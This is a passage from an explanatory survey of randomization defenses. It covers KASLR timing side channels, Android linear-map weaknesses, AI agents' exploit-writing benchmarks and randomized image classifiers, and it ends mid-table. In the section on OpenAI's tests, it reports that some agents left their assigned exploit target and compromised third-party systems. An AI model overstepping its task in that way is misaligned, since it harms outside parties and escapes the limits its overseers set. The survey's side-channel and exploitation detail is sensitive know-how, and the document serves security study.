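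Marten van Dijk, Ari Juels, Alina Oprea and Ronald Rivest devised FlipIt, a game about when to move. Two players compete for control of a resource, such as a server. Either can take control at any time by making a move, which deducts a fixed amount from that player's score, and neither can see who has control until they move. The attacker moves by breaking in, while the defender might move by restoring the server and replacing its passwords.

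Suppose the defender resets the server every ten hours, and the attacker breaks in at times unrelated to the resets. Each break-in lasts five hours on average. If control is worth $100 an hour and a break-in costs $600, the attacker loses an average of $100 each time and has no reason to continue.

An attacker who knows when the resets happen can break in just after one, keep control for almost ten hours and make a profit of nearly $400. Randomizing the intervals doesn't help if the attacker can see each reset, because the average wait for the next one is still ten hours. The defender would have to reset the server at least every six hours to make the attack unprofitable.

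### When a schedule becomes an adaptive defense

All these schedules are static. Even TASR, which responds to events, rerandomizes after output without checking whether the output leaked anything.

A defense is adaptive if signs of an attack change its schedule. For example, a server might randomize its layout again after a crash, or do so more often when a monitor flags suspicious traffic. An attacker may find a way to probe without setting off these triggers, so Evans and colleagues recommend combining them with a timer.

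*Securely Sharing Randomized Code That Flies* presents Mardu, a system that re-randomizes code when triggered instead of continuously. The paper reports a slowdown of 5.5 percent on standard test programs and 4.4 percent on Nginx. Mardu also lets programs share one randomized copy of a library, which saves memory. How much re-randomization it avoids depends on how rarely the trigger goes off, and an attacker might set it off on purpose to slow the system down.

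This kind of adaptation changes when the system draws but not what it draws from, so it can't remove a shared weakness.

### Evidence from systems in use

Most of the evidence for continuous redrawing comes from test machines. When Shuffler's designers announced it in 2016, Columbia University's *New Software Continuously Scrambles Code to Foil Cyber Attacks* reported that, before releasing it, they wanted to make it easier to use on untested software and better at resisting attacks that exploit server crashes. Three years later, Ahmed and colleagues tried to obtain six redrawing systems and could test only Shuffler. Two weren't available, two had technical faults, and policy restrictions kept them from using TASR. In 2016, Okhravi, Streilein and Bauer called for measurements from systems in everyday operation, which would show how often redraws stop real attacks and how much trouble they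 cause.

The cases from 2025 and 2026 mainly show what happens when memory layouts aren't re-randomized while programs run. The address leak that Project Zero found in Apple's software in 2025 mattered because a leaked library address stays valid until the machine restarts. In the nginx attacks of 2026, giving each new worker its own layout would have disrupted byte-by-byte guessing, but it wouldn't have stopped the attack that leaks an address from a worker and uses it against that same worker. To stop that attack, the server would have had to move the memory at the leaked address before the next request.

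Load balancing can make a leaked address useless even if nothing is re-randomized, which is partly why Weems and colleagues found Google's cloud services so hard to attack. This is some indirect evidence that making leaks expire works in practice.

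## Kernel randomization and hardware side channels

The kernel is the core of an operating system and manages the machine's memory and hardware, so an attacker who takes it over controls every program on the machine. Kernel address space layout randomization (KASLR) hides where the kernel's code and data are. The system chooses their positions at random when the machine starts and keeps them until the next restart.

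The draw is often small. Windows 7 had 64 possible positions for its kernel, according to Hund, Willems and Holz (2013), in *Practical Timing Side Channel Attacks Against Kernel Space ASLR*. On 64-bit Intel and AMD machines, Linux chooses from a range of 1 GB but uses only multiples of 2 MB, which leaves

2^30 / 2^21 = 512

positions, or nine bits of entropy. *KASLD*, a collection of tools for finding Linux kernel addresses, gives this figure and adds that a single leaked pointer reveals the position of all the kernel's code.

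At the rate of the 2004 Apache attack, an attacker could guess a nine-bit secret in a few seconds. But a wrong guess about the kernel's position usually crashes the whole machine, and positions are randomized again when it restarts. Hund and colleagues ruled out guessing because the attacker gets only one try.

### Measuring addresses by time

A local attacker already runs code on the machine, perhaps through a malicious app, and attacks the kernel to escape the restrictions on that code. Unlike a remote attacker, who sees only what the machine sends over the network, a local attacker shares a processor with the kernel and can call it millions of times and time every call. Log files and kernel bugs have also revealed addresses to local users, but developers can fix such leaks. Hund and colleagues assumed that no such leaks existed and looked for a leak in the hardware.

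Programs use virtual addresses, which the processor translates into physical locations in memory chips. It looks up translations in page tables, which also record which code may use each page of memory. These lookups are slow, so the processor keeps recent results in a small store called the translation lookaside buffer, or translation buffer for short. This makes the next access to the same page faster.

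At the time, operating systems normally included the kernel in every program's page tables and relied on permission bits to keep programs out. If a program tried to read a kernel address, the processor first looked up the translation and then denied access. The program could not read the contents, but it could measure how long the denial took.

One attack by Hund and colleagues tries to access the same kernel address twice. The processor blocks both attempts. If a page exists at that address, the processor stores its translation during the first attempt, so it blocks the second sooner than it would if there were no page. On one Intel processor, a second attempt blocked within 5,005 clock cycles indicated an existing page. The researchers tested all of kernel memory this way on three Intel machines and a virtual machine, and classified 94.9 to 99.7 percent of pages correctly in 17 to 73 seconds.

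The resulting map shows which pages are occupied but not what they contain. However, Windows frees some of a driver's pages after loading it, and the pattern of gaps stays much the same after a restart. Hund and colleagues compared the map with patterns they had recorded earlier and located 21 of the 141 drivers on one machine, with no mistakes. Those drivers contained more than 7 MB of code, easily enough for a code-reuse attack.

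This attack failed on an AMD processor, which stored no translation after a refusal. Another attack, which worked on that processor too, made the kernel run a chosen function to load its translation, then timed a refused jump to each candidate page. Finding one driver this way could take 13 minutes, or about a minute if the attacker had already narrowed the search.

A larger range of positions would help less than it seems. A 64-bit Intel machine with 48-bit addresses has room for 2^36 pages, or about 69 billion. But its page tables form a tree with four levels, and each table has 512 entries. Timing can also reveal how far down the tree a lookup got, so an attacker can rule out an empty branch with one test. Following one occupied branch down to a single page takes at most

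4 × 512 = 2,048

tests. As with the stack canary, searching in pieces cancels most of the entropy.

Hund and colleagues proposed making all refusals take equally long by adding a delay to the operating system's handler for them. Ordinary programs rarely touch kernel addresses, so the delay caused no noticeable slowdown. The delay stopped both of these attacks but not a third, which found the kernel's physical address by timing the processor's data cache. That attack worked on Windows because the kernel's virtual address was always its physical address plus a fixed number. Hund and colleagues pointed out that a physical address would be useless to an attacker if the system randomized virtual addresses independently.

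### Timing without a refusal

In *Prefetch Side-Channel Attacks*, Gruss, Maurice and colleagues (2016) found a way to time kernel addresses without causing any refusals. A prefetch instruction signals the processor to load data that a program will soon need. On Intel processors, this instruction did not check the permission marks, so a program could prefetch a kernel address and time the lookup, and the operating system could not add a delay.

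Gruss's thesis, *Software-based Microarchitectural Attacks* (2017), reprints the paper with timings from one laptop. A prefetch took 181 cycles if the data was in the processor's cache, and 383 if the processor had only the address translation. For addresses with no page, it took 222 to 246 cycles, depending on where in the page tables the lookup ended. Single measurements vary, so the attack repeats each one hundreds of times and takes the median.

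To find a particular driver on Windows 10, Gruss and colleagues first located the occupied pages in the region reserved for drivers, which took about 0.3 seconds. They then emptied the processor's caches, called the driver and timed a prefetch of each candidate address. A fast prefetch meant the driver had just used that address. This second step took 12 seconds on average. On Windows 7 it took 490 seconds, because the first step left more candidates.

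Prefetching could also reveal physical addresses on Linux, where the kernel maps all physical memory into its own part of the address space. Because of this map, called the linear map, everything in an ordinary program's memory has a second address there. An attacker who knows that address can prepare false kernel data in their own program and use a kernel flaw to make the kernel read it there. On a rented Amazon machine, the search for this address took 46 seconds per gigabyte of physical memory, or just under ten hours for the maximum of 768 GB.

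The search for physical addresses failed on Android phones. Arm processors have one register for a program's page tables and another for the kernel's, and the prefetch instruction did not load data through the kernel's page tables.

### Separate page tables and Meltdown

All these attacks on Intel processors relied on the kernel being in the page tables used while an ordinary program runs. Gruss and colleagues proposed removing the kernel from those tables and switching to different ones whenever a program called the kernel. They estimated a slowdown of 0.06 to 5.09 percent, with the highest figure for a database test that called the kernel often.

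A year later, *KASLR is Dead* (Gruss, Lipp and colleagues, 2017) presented a working version for Linux called KAISER, which gives each process two sets of page tables. The set for ordinary program code contains the program's memory and only the few kernel pages needed to enter the kernel. The other set contains the whole kernel and the program's memory. The two top-level tables are side by side in physical memory, so the processor can switch between them by changing one bit of an address. KAISER stopped the double-refusal and prefetch attacks, as well as one that used an Intel feature to suppress refusals. It slowed the test machine by 0.28 percent.

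Gruss (2017) offered KAISER to the Linux developers that May to make KASLR effective again. He wrote that many researchers basically considered KASLR dead on 64-bit Intel-type processors.

In January 2018, researchers including several of KAISER's designers published Meltdown, a far more serious attack. When a program tried to read a kernel address, most Intel processors of the time briefly calculated with the value before blocking the read. The processor then discarded the results, but they left traces in its cache, and the program could recover the value by timing memory accesses. Meltdown could therefore reveal the kernel's contents, such as passwords and encryption keys, not just its layout.

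KAISER also prevented Meltdown, because the processor couldn't fetch a value from a page that was no longer in its page tables. Linux adopted a version called kernel page-table isolation, and Windows and macOS made similar changes. This protection against Meltdown doesn't depend on a secret, so it works even if the attacker knows every kernel address.

Separating the kernel's page tables from the program's protected KASLR only partly. A few kernel pages have to stay in the program's page tables, and the 2022 EntryBleed attack used prefetching to find them and calculate the position of the rest. Newer Intel processors block Meltdown in hardware, so Linux leaves the separation off on them to save time, which makes the older timing attacks on KASLR possible again.

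### Kernel defenses that make leaks more precise

Earlier timing attacks revealed where large regions of the kernel began, but many exploits also need the address of one small object, such as a record of a user's permissions. In *When Good Kernel Defenses Go Bad*, Maar, Giner and colleagues (2025) examined 127 kernel defenses that a Linux security project recommends or that Google uses in a bug bounty program, and found that three of them help attackers locate such objects.

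Linux normally maps most of its memory in 2 MB pages, so a hit in the translation buffer narrows an object's location only to a 2 MB range. The three defenses put objects on 4 KB pages, which makes the same measurement 512 times more precise. The table shows how long it took to locate objects with each defense enabled.

| Defense | Purpose | Objects located | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only driver code | Keeps attackers from altering loaded code | Heap objects and page tables | 6.6–17.8 |
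| Virtual heap | Keeps freed memory from holding a different kind of object | Heap objects | 0.4–6.6 |
| Virtual stack | Detects overflows of the kernel's stack | Current stack | 0.3 |

A single call to the kernel uses many addresses, so the attacker has to work out which one belongs to the target. Suppose the attacker has filled two pages, one after the other, with messages that the kernel stores for programs. Reading a message from the first page uses entries 2, 5 and 6 of the translation buffer. Reading another from the same page uses entries 2, 4 and 6, and reading one from the second page uses entries 1, 3 and 6. The first two calls share entries 2 and 6, but the third also uses entry 6, so entry 2 must belong to the first page. In practice, the attacker has to narrow down 976 entries this way.

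The attacker then knows the page but not where each message is on it. That is enough, because the attacker controls all of them.

A single run found the right address between 51 and 98 percent of the time. The attacker can usually tell when a run has failed, and repeating failed runs raised the success rate to at least 96 percent for every object in the table. The attacks worked on Intel processors from the 8th to the 14th generation, all with page-table separation off. Maar and colleagues did not test AMD or Arm processors. They also used the addresses to take over the kernel, which succeeded at least 99.99 percent of the time over thousands of runs. But they supplied the initial memory flaw through a helper module, so this figure measures only the last part of an attack.

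They consider the first two defenses worth having despite the leak, because both make memory flaws much harder to exploit. But they argue that the virtual stack makes the system less secure overall, since kernel stack overflows are rare and other defenses also deal with them.

One remedy is to keep driver code in its own 2 MB regions, so that protecting it doesn't split the pages of other objects. Mapping the heap and stacks in larger pages would also help, but would require redesigning how the kernel allocates memory. Page-table separation would block the measurement too, but Maar and colleagues say it would slow the system significantly, although KAISER's original overhead was 0.28 percent. Intel has begun adding a feature to its processors that rejects a program's attempt to access kernel addresses before any lookup starts, so the rejection no longer depends on what is in the page tables.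 Maar and colleagues expect this to stop prefetch attacks but warn that attackers may find another signal.

### A fixed map on Arm phones

In November 2025 Project Zero reported that attackers could find kernel data on Google's Pixel phones without measuring anything. Seth Jenkins, a researcher there, had a flaw that let him write to any kernel address but no leak to tell him which address to use. He found that on 64-bit Arm Linux, the linear map always starts at the same address. Pixel phones also load the kernel at the same physical address every time they start. On Android, the relation between the two kinds of address, in hexadecimal, is

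linear-map address = physical address − 0x80000000 + 0xffffff8000000000.

Jenkins tried this on the setting that tells the kernel which program to run when it needs to load a driver. On a Pixel 9, the kernel starts at physical address 0x80010000, and the setting is 0x1fe2398 bytes after that, at 0x81ff2398. The formula gives the linear-map address 0xffffff8001ff2398. He found the setting at that address both before and after restarting the phone.

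KASLR still moved the kernel's main address, but the kernel could also write to the same data at a fixed address in the linear map. Code in the linear map can't run, so the fixed address doesn't give an attacker usable gadgets. Project Zero notes that kernel attackers often don't need gadgets, because the ability to read and write any data is usually enough.

The linear map doesn't move because Linux allows memory to be added to a running machine, a feature Android uses to share memory with virtual machines. Android's kernel uses 39-bit addresses, which limits the map to 256 GB. The kernel starts the map at the lowest possible address to leave as much room as possible for memory that might be added later. A phone with 16 GB of memory would have plenty of room to shift the map, but the kernel reserves that room. Project Zero says developers could support both adding memory and randomizing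 the map but chose not to invest the effort.

Many other phones, such as the Samsung S25, load the kernel at a random physical address. That hides the location of the kernel's own data, but an attacker can still fill memory with chosen data and predict where some of it will be. Jenkins allocated about 5 GB on a Samsung S23 after each of 100 restarts and received certain physical pages every time. An attacker could place false kernel data on such a page and calculate its linear-map address. Jenkins ran all these tests soon after a restart, and he expects the method to be less reliable on a phone that has been running for a long time.

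Jenkins reported the fixed map to the Linux kernel team and the fixed loading address to the Pixel team. Both teams considered the behavior intentional. The Pixel team might randomize the loading address later as a new feature, but there were no immediate plans to randomize the map.

### The patches of 2026

Soon afterwards, in December 2025, the Linux developer Ard Biesheuvel of Google proposed a way to make the map random again and asked whether others wanted it, but he got few replies. In January he asked whether randomizing the kernel's physical address would be enough instead. Jenkins (2026) answered on the Linux Arm mailing list that it wouldn't, because an attacker who allocates nearly all of a phone's memory can predict the address of one of those pages with more than 90 percent accuracy.

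Biesheuvel then worked on patches that leave the map where it is but remove the kernel's writable data from it. An attacker can still calculate the data's old address, but nothing is mapped there anymore. In the version of May 29, 2026, Biesheuvel explains that the kernel's code and constants stay in the map as read-only because they are mostly the same as in the published kernel file. Like page-table separation, the patches remove access instead of hiding an address. They don't cover memory that an attacker has filled, which stays in the map at a predictable address.

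On June 2 Will Deacon, who maintains the Arm version of Linux, accepted the series. It went into linux-next, where developers test changes for coming releases, and a tester reported that it stopped the Raspberry Pi 3 and 4 from starting. By June 5 Deacon had added several fixes to the branch for the next release. Biesheuvel proposed another fix that month for a crash that occurred only with certain debugging options.

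### What KASLR still protects

Jenkins wrote in 2022 that KASLR was "no longer an effective mitigation against local attackers", and in its 2025 report Project Zero still advised against relying on it, particularly against attackers who can run code on the machine. But Project Zero also reported that neither it nor Google's Threat Intelligence Group had seen a real attack on Android that used a hardware side channel to get past KASLR. In December 2025, more than nine years after researchers discovered the hardware methods, Jenkins added that real attackers still seemed to overwhelmingly prefer other methods, such as using the fixed linear map.

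This doesn't show that side channels are impractical. Maar and colleagues point out that security researchers have used them in several kernel exploits, including some from Project Zero. Attackers on Android had less need for them while they could simply calculate an address. Once the patches reach phones, some attackers may turn to timing, but they will need a method that works reliably on each phone's processor. Project Zero supports repairing KASLR for this reason. The two fixed addresses had made Jenkins's exploit much simpler and probably more reliable.

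KASLR protects better against remote attackers, who can't time the processor's lookups from inside the machine. With 512 possible positions and no leak, a network attack that depends on the kernel's address would crash the machine 511 times out of 512. Some flaws leak kernel addresses remotely, and *KASLD* lists examples involving network packet headers and Bluetooth. As with ordinary ASLR, the attacker then needs a second flaw, which developers can fix without changing the processor.

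## AI agents attacking randomized software

Randomizing memory addresses often forces an attacker to find a second flaw that leaks an address, which used to take skilled people a long time. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's language model Claude Mythos Preview wrote some exploits in hours that professional testers said would have taken them weeks. The model works as an agent, which means it reads code, runs commands and uses the results to decide what to try next. In April 2026 Anthropic released it only to selected companies and open-source developers, so that they could start securing their software first.

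### The same attacks with defenses off and on

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from 898 real flaws that developers have since repaired. Of these, 520 are in ordinary programs such as the video tool FFmpeg, 193 are in the Linux kernel, and 185 are in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. For each flaw, the agent receives the source code, the compiled program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. The agent then has two hours to turn that input into an attack that runs unauthorized code.

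Every target contains a secret string that the agent can read only by running such code. AI judges also check the record of each attack, because the agent may have obtained the string through an easier flaw than the assigned one. Two of the researchers classified 58 attacks by hand. A judge based on GPT-5.5 agreed with them on all 58, while a judge based on Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly accepted two attacks that used unrelated flaws. Mythos Preview's total may be slightly too high because only the Claude judge assessed its attacks.

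Wang and colleagues first ran the agents with the standard defenses off, then switched the defenses on and reran the tasks each model had solved.

| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 |
| Four other models together | 30 → 0 | 7 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 38 → 0 |

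The defenses stopped most of the attacks but worked less well against the stronger models. GPT-5.4 still succeeded on 6 percent of the tasks it had solved without them, GPT-5.5 on 18 percent, and Mythos Preview on 29 percent.

Part of the drop may be due to luck. Suppose an agent has an even chance of solving each of 100 tasks, and the defenses make no difference. It solves about 50 on the first run. If the researchers rerun only those 50 with the defenses on, it solves about 25, and the defenses seem to have stopped half the attacks. Wang and colleagues gave each task one attempt, so their figures don't show how large this effect was.

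### Which defenses stopped the attacks

The researchers switched the defenses on in groups, which for ordinary programs meant ASLR and stack canaries together. Both depend on a random secret, so the drop from 107 to 25 reflects randomization in a broad sense, but nobody can tell how much of it is due to ASLR.

In the other two areas, each bundle included a defense that doesn't depend on a secret. V8 had ASLR and a heap sandbox, which confines a corrupted JavaScript object to its own region of memory. The kernel had KASLR and a restriction on user namespaces, a Linux feature that gives ordinary programs access to more of the kernel's code. The restriction may prevent an attacker from reaching some flaws, wherever the kernel is in memory, so it could account for much of the drop from 12 to 3.

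The paper's appendices explain how to switch each defense on or off separately in the benchmark, but they don't report results for each defense. The closest thing to a breakdown is one case study, in which GPT-5.4 turned a flaw that crashed only a test version of V8 into a full attack on the release version. The attack failed once the defenses were on. Wang and colleagues explain that ASLR kept the model from reliably working out addresses, while the sandboxes blocked later steps.

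The attacks that worked despite randomization used known methods. Agents got around ASLR by changing only part of an address and guessing a few bits. They got around KASLR by using side channels or by changing kernel settings like the one Jenkins found on the Pixel.

Agents were also good at finding flaws they hadn't been pointed to. With the defenses off, Mythos Preview obtained 69 secret strings through a flaw other than the assigned one, and GPT-5.5 obtained 90. The same skill helps an attacker find a leak when an attack needs one.

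OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that during one test on ExploitGym, some agents left the assigned target and compromised a third party's systems. OpenAI later simulated the situation with the hardest tasks and added tempting targets in the surrounding systems. Its GPT-5.6 Sol model tried to access them in 56 percent of the tests, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. Randomizing the assigned program's layout would not have protected those other systems.

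### A browser engine with every defense on

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested agents on 41 V8 flaws with all of the engine's usual defenses switched on. For each flaw, the agent gets a description, the patch that fixes it, and 300 turns. The benchmark divides an attack into 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running the attacker's own code. In three of these steps, the agent leaks addresses that ASLR is supposed to hide.

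The benchmark also uses randomness to prevent cheating. It draws new secret values for each check and repeats the check with a different memory layout, so an agent can't pass by copying an address from an earlier run.

Mythos Preview exploited 18 of the 41 flaws to run its own code. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) counted 21 when they included runs in which the benchmark prompted the model to use its turns well. In Lee and Brumley's tests, GPT-5.5 was the only other model to run its own code, which it did on a single flaw using OpenAI's own agent software.

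The heap sandbox seems to have been a bigger obstacle than ASLR. Most models could trigger the flaws but didn't escape the sandbox. Mythos Preview escaped in more than half of the cases and took control of the program in almost half. An attacker has to deal with ASLR between those two steps, so ASLR can have stopped few of the model's attacks.

For one flaw, Mythos Preview built an attack that worked almost every time, while the publicly known attacks had depended on luck. A server that counts crashes can catch an attacker who keeps guessing, but not one whose attack works the first time.

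With the defenses on, Mythos Preview solved 44 percent of the flaws in ExploitBench but only 17 of the 185 V8 tasks in ExploitGym, or 9 percent. The benchmarks use different kinds of flaws. ExploitGym includes crashes found by automated testing, some of which may be impossible to exploit, and it does not give the agent the patch. ExploitBench uses flaws for which Google offered $10,000 to the first person with a working attack, so its result is better evidence of how well the defenses protect a flaw that is worth attacking.

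### Two kernels under remote attack

In their April report, Carlini and colleagues describe attacks on two kernels, only one of which randomizes its addresses. Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in a FreeBSD file-sharing service that runs inside the kernel. Without further human help, it built an attack that gave anyone on the internet full control of the machine.

Two common defenses were missing. The compiler had not added a canary to the vulnerable function, and FreeBSD doesn't randomize its kernel's address, so the attacker could find gadgets without a leak. The attack still needed one value that an outsider would have had to guess from 2^32 possibilities, but Mythos Preview discovered that the server gave out enough information to narrow this to a few guesses.

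The model also found several memory flaws in Linux that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had failed to exploit any of them. Carlini and colleagues credit Linux's layers of defenses, which include KASLR. The comparison with FreeBSD suggests that KASLR helped, but it doesn't isolate KASLR's effect, because the flaws were different and Linux had other defenses that the FreeBSD function lacked.

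Mythos Preview did better when it could already run programs on the Linux machine. It built nearly a dozen attacks that gained full control by combining two, three or four flaws. In one, the first flaw revealed the kernel's layout, the second let the model read an important record, and the third let it write to memory. The model also found a place where the kernel gives an address to ordinary programs by design, which defeats KASLR without any memory error.

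Mythos Preview had similar results with known flaws. It selected 40 as promising from a list of 100 that developers had recorded in 2024 and 2025, and built working local attacks for more than half of the 40. However, the two attacks that Carlini and colleagues describe in detail need a permission that most well-secured machines don't grant.

### Tedium and hard barriers

Carlini and colleagues distinguish defenses that make an attack tedious from those that set a hard barrier. Agents working in large numbers get through tedious steps quickly, so defenses that rely on "friction rather than hard barriers" may become considerably weaker. They count KASLR and non-executable memory among the hard barriers.

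Non-executable memory fits that description because it works no matter how much the attacker knows about the system. KASLR fits it less well because it depends on a secret that can leak. The local attacks in Anthropic's report support the warnings from Jenkins and Project Zero about attackers who can already run code on the machine.

KASLR is arguably still a hard barrier. Without an address leak, an agent needs as many guesses as a person, and each wrong guess usually crashes the machine.

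But an attacker can search for a leak, and agents make searching cheap. Suppose one flaw in ten reveals a useful address. Someone who finds three flaws has at least one leak with probability

1 − 0.9^3 ≈ 0.27,

while a group of agents that finds 40 has one with probability

1 − 0.9^40 ≈ 0.99.

KASLR is therefore a hard barrier only when the attacker cannot leak kernel addresses. That is more likely for a remote attacker than for a local one, who can also infer addresses from processor timing without finding a software flaw. The results on Linux fit this pattern, since Mythos Preview gained control locally but not remotely.

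### Newer models in autumn 2026

The May scores no longer show what agents can do. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 100 percent on ExploitBench. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that a flaw earns full credit if any of five attempts ends with the model running its own code. OpenAI suspects that the model memorized some of the older flaws during training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and exploited a different one from memory.

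OpenAI therefore tested Astra on 20 V8 flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0 percent on these flaws and 42.4 percent on ExploitGym, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version for security work, to a small group of approved customers. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5 percent on ExploitGym. The 157 tasks Mythos Preview completed in May amounted to 17.5 percent.

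These ExploitGym scores aren't strictly comparable, because OpenAI tested Astra on a revised version with 869 tasks and limited how much text the model could produce instead of how long it could run. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the defenses were on, so we can't tell from Astra's score how much they still help. The May rerun measures that more directly. But stronger models had a larger share of their attacks survive the defenses, so Astra's share is probably higher than Mythos Preview's 29 percent.

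Tests on complete, well-defended systems support this. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra a goal and up to 64 helper agents but no advice. After 29 hours, it had built an attack that took over a widely used browser and escaped its sandbox. The experts then noticed that this copy lacked some of the browser's usual defenses, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also went from an ordinary user's account to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

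The security company Irregular found clearer limits to Astra's abilities. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular and OpenAI used different targets and methods, so both results can be right.

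The largest set of new results concerns Linux. In a single run, an OpenAI system confirmed 948 flaws that let a local user take full control, and wrote a patch for each. *A thousand fewer paths to root* (OpenAI) puts the cost at $1.2 million, and *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) puts it at roughly $1,280 per flaw. Bot Mutiny reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, with the same software around it, had exploited only 166.

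All 948 are local flaws, so they don't overturn the April finding that Linux withstood Mythos Preview's remote attacks.

Agents can also help attackers exploit a flaw before its patch reaches users. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Jaeho Lee (2026) found that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, turned published fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases before users had the updates. Each attack needed one click from the victim and cost about $1,000 to develop. In May, an earlier version, GLM-5.1, had solved four ExploitGym tasks with the defenses off and none with them on.

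## Randomized image classifiers

Researchers have also used randomization to protect AI models. Much of this work concerns image classifiers, neural networks that assign a label such as "penguin" to a picture.

### Adversarial examples and transfer

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. NVIDIA's *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)* shows a well-known case in which a network labels a photo "panda" with 57.7 percent confidence, then labels it "gibbon" with 99.3 percent confidence after a change too faint for people to notice.

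Attackers find such changes with the gradient, which measures how the network's output would respond to a small change in each pixel. They use it to adjust the image, much as developers use gradients to adjust the weights during training. An iterative attack takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. A common rule limits the total change to 8 levels per color value, on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

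Small changes to an image can have a large effect because it contains so many values. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If changing a single value by one level raises the score of a wrong label by only 0.00001, changing all of them by 8 levels raises it by about 12, often enough to change the label.

Adversarial examples also transfer, meaning that one built against a particular network often fools others trained separately for the same task. An attacker who can't see a model's weights can train a substitute on its outputs, build adversarial examples against the substitute and submit them to the real model. Secret weights therefore protect a classifier less than a secret memory layout protects a program.

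### Fresh draws and fixed secrets

A defender can pick a random secret once, such as a noise pattern to add to every image, and keep using it. The classifier then always gives the same answer to the same image, so an attacker can learn by trial and error which changes to an image fool it.

Alternatively, the defender can draw fresh randomness for every query. The attacker then can't predict the next draw from earlier ones, but can resubmit the same image in the hope that the attack succeeds on another draw.

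Most of the defenses below use fresh randomness. Researchers usually test them against an attacker who knows the weights, the design and the probability of each random outcome, but not which outcome is drawn.

### Attacking the average

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, randomly enlarged each 299-pixel-wide image and then placed it at a random position inside a black frame 331 pixels wide. The 12,528 possible combinations of size and position gave about 13.6 bits of entropy. The defense required no retraining and came second among 107 teams in a 2017 competition.

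Xie and colleagues tested the defense against attacks built on a few fixed combinations. They thought that an attack on all 12,528 combinations at once was computationally impossible and might never converge.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed that the attacker doesn't need to try them all. Let f(x)_j be the probability that the network assigns to label j for image x, and let t be a transformation that the defense draws from a set T. To make the classifier answer j, the attacker looks for an image x', close to the original, that maximizes

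E_{t∼T} [ f(t(x'))_j ],

the average probability of label j over all the random transformations. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so

∇ E_{t∼T} [ f(t(x'))_j ] = E_{t∼T} [ ∇ f(t(x'))_j ] ≈ (1/k) × the sum of ∇ f(t_i(x'))_j for i = 1 to k.

At each step, the attacker draws k transformations on their own computer, averages the k gradients and uses the average to change the image. If three draws give gradients of +3, −2 and +2 for one pixel, the average is +1, so the attacker brightens the pixel, even though the second gradient alone would favor darkening it.

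The number of draws the attacker needs depends on how much the gradients vary, not on how many transformations exist. Similarly, an opinion poll doesn't need more respondents in a larger country. Athalye and colleagues found that ten draws per step were enough against another randomized defense.

The table shows the accuracy of one network, Inception-v3, with the random resizing and framing. The first three results are from Xie and colleagues, and the last is from Athalye and colleagues.

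| How the attacker built the images | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No attack | 97.3 |
| Without knowing about the randomization | 96.9 |
| On a few fixed combinations | 32.8 |
| On the average over random draws | 0.0 |

Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten, so the result didn't depend on lucky random draws.

Averaging over layouts doesn't help an attacker defeat ASLR, because an address that is right for one layout is wrong for nearly all others. But a resized image must still be recognizable to the same network, and a single change to the image can fool that network at almost any size and position. Such a change corresponds to the shared exploit in the game with k variants.

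Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from a 2018 conference, including random resizing. Seven seemed strong because their gradients were missing, misleading or random. The researchers' new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. One of the six used random image transformations, and its designers had credited its success largely to attackers not knowing the random choices.

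The most robust of the nine defenses used adversarial training, which adds correctly labeled adversarial examples to the training data. It kept 47 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos in ten classes, under attacks that changed pixel values by up to 8 levels. Adversarial training changes the model in response to attacks, although only before deployment, and doesn't depend on a secret.

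### The barrage of random transforms

Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019), in *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, tried to make the average too hard to attack. Their system, BaRT, draws up to ten of 25 transformations for each image and applies them in random order with random settings. The transformations include blurring, adding noise and reducing the number of colors. The number of possible sequences of ten is

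25! / 15! ≈ 12 trillion,

or about 43 bits of entropy, even without the random settings.

The researchers could always defeat a transformation used on its own. When ten were combined, accuracy under attack was 36 percent on ImageNet, a set of photos in 1,000 classes, compared with 1.5 percent for adversarial training. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 76 to 65 percent. According to NVIDIA's article, running all the test attacks took almost a year of computing on one of its DGX machines. The article presents this computing time as part of the protection.

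Those attacks had to handle transformations that have no usable gradient, such as rounding colors. Raff and colleagues trained small networks to imitate the transformations and used the imitations' gradients instead. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) found in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* that the imitations were poor. Each output pixel could depend only on input pixels less than 11 positions away, so an imitation could not reproduce cropping, which moves pixels much farther.

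Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt BaRT because the original code wasn't public, and tested it on ten ImageNet classes. They also built their own version using only transformations with usable gradients and tuned its settings for robustness.

| Defense | Attack | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
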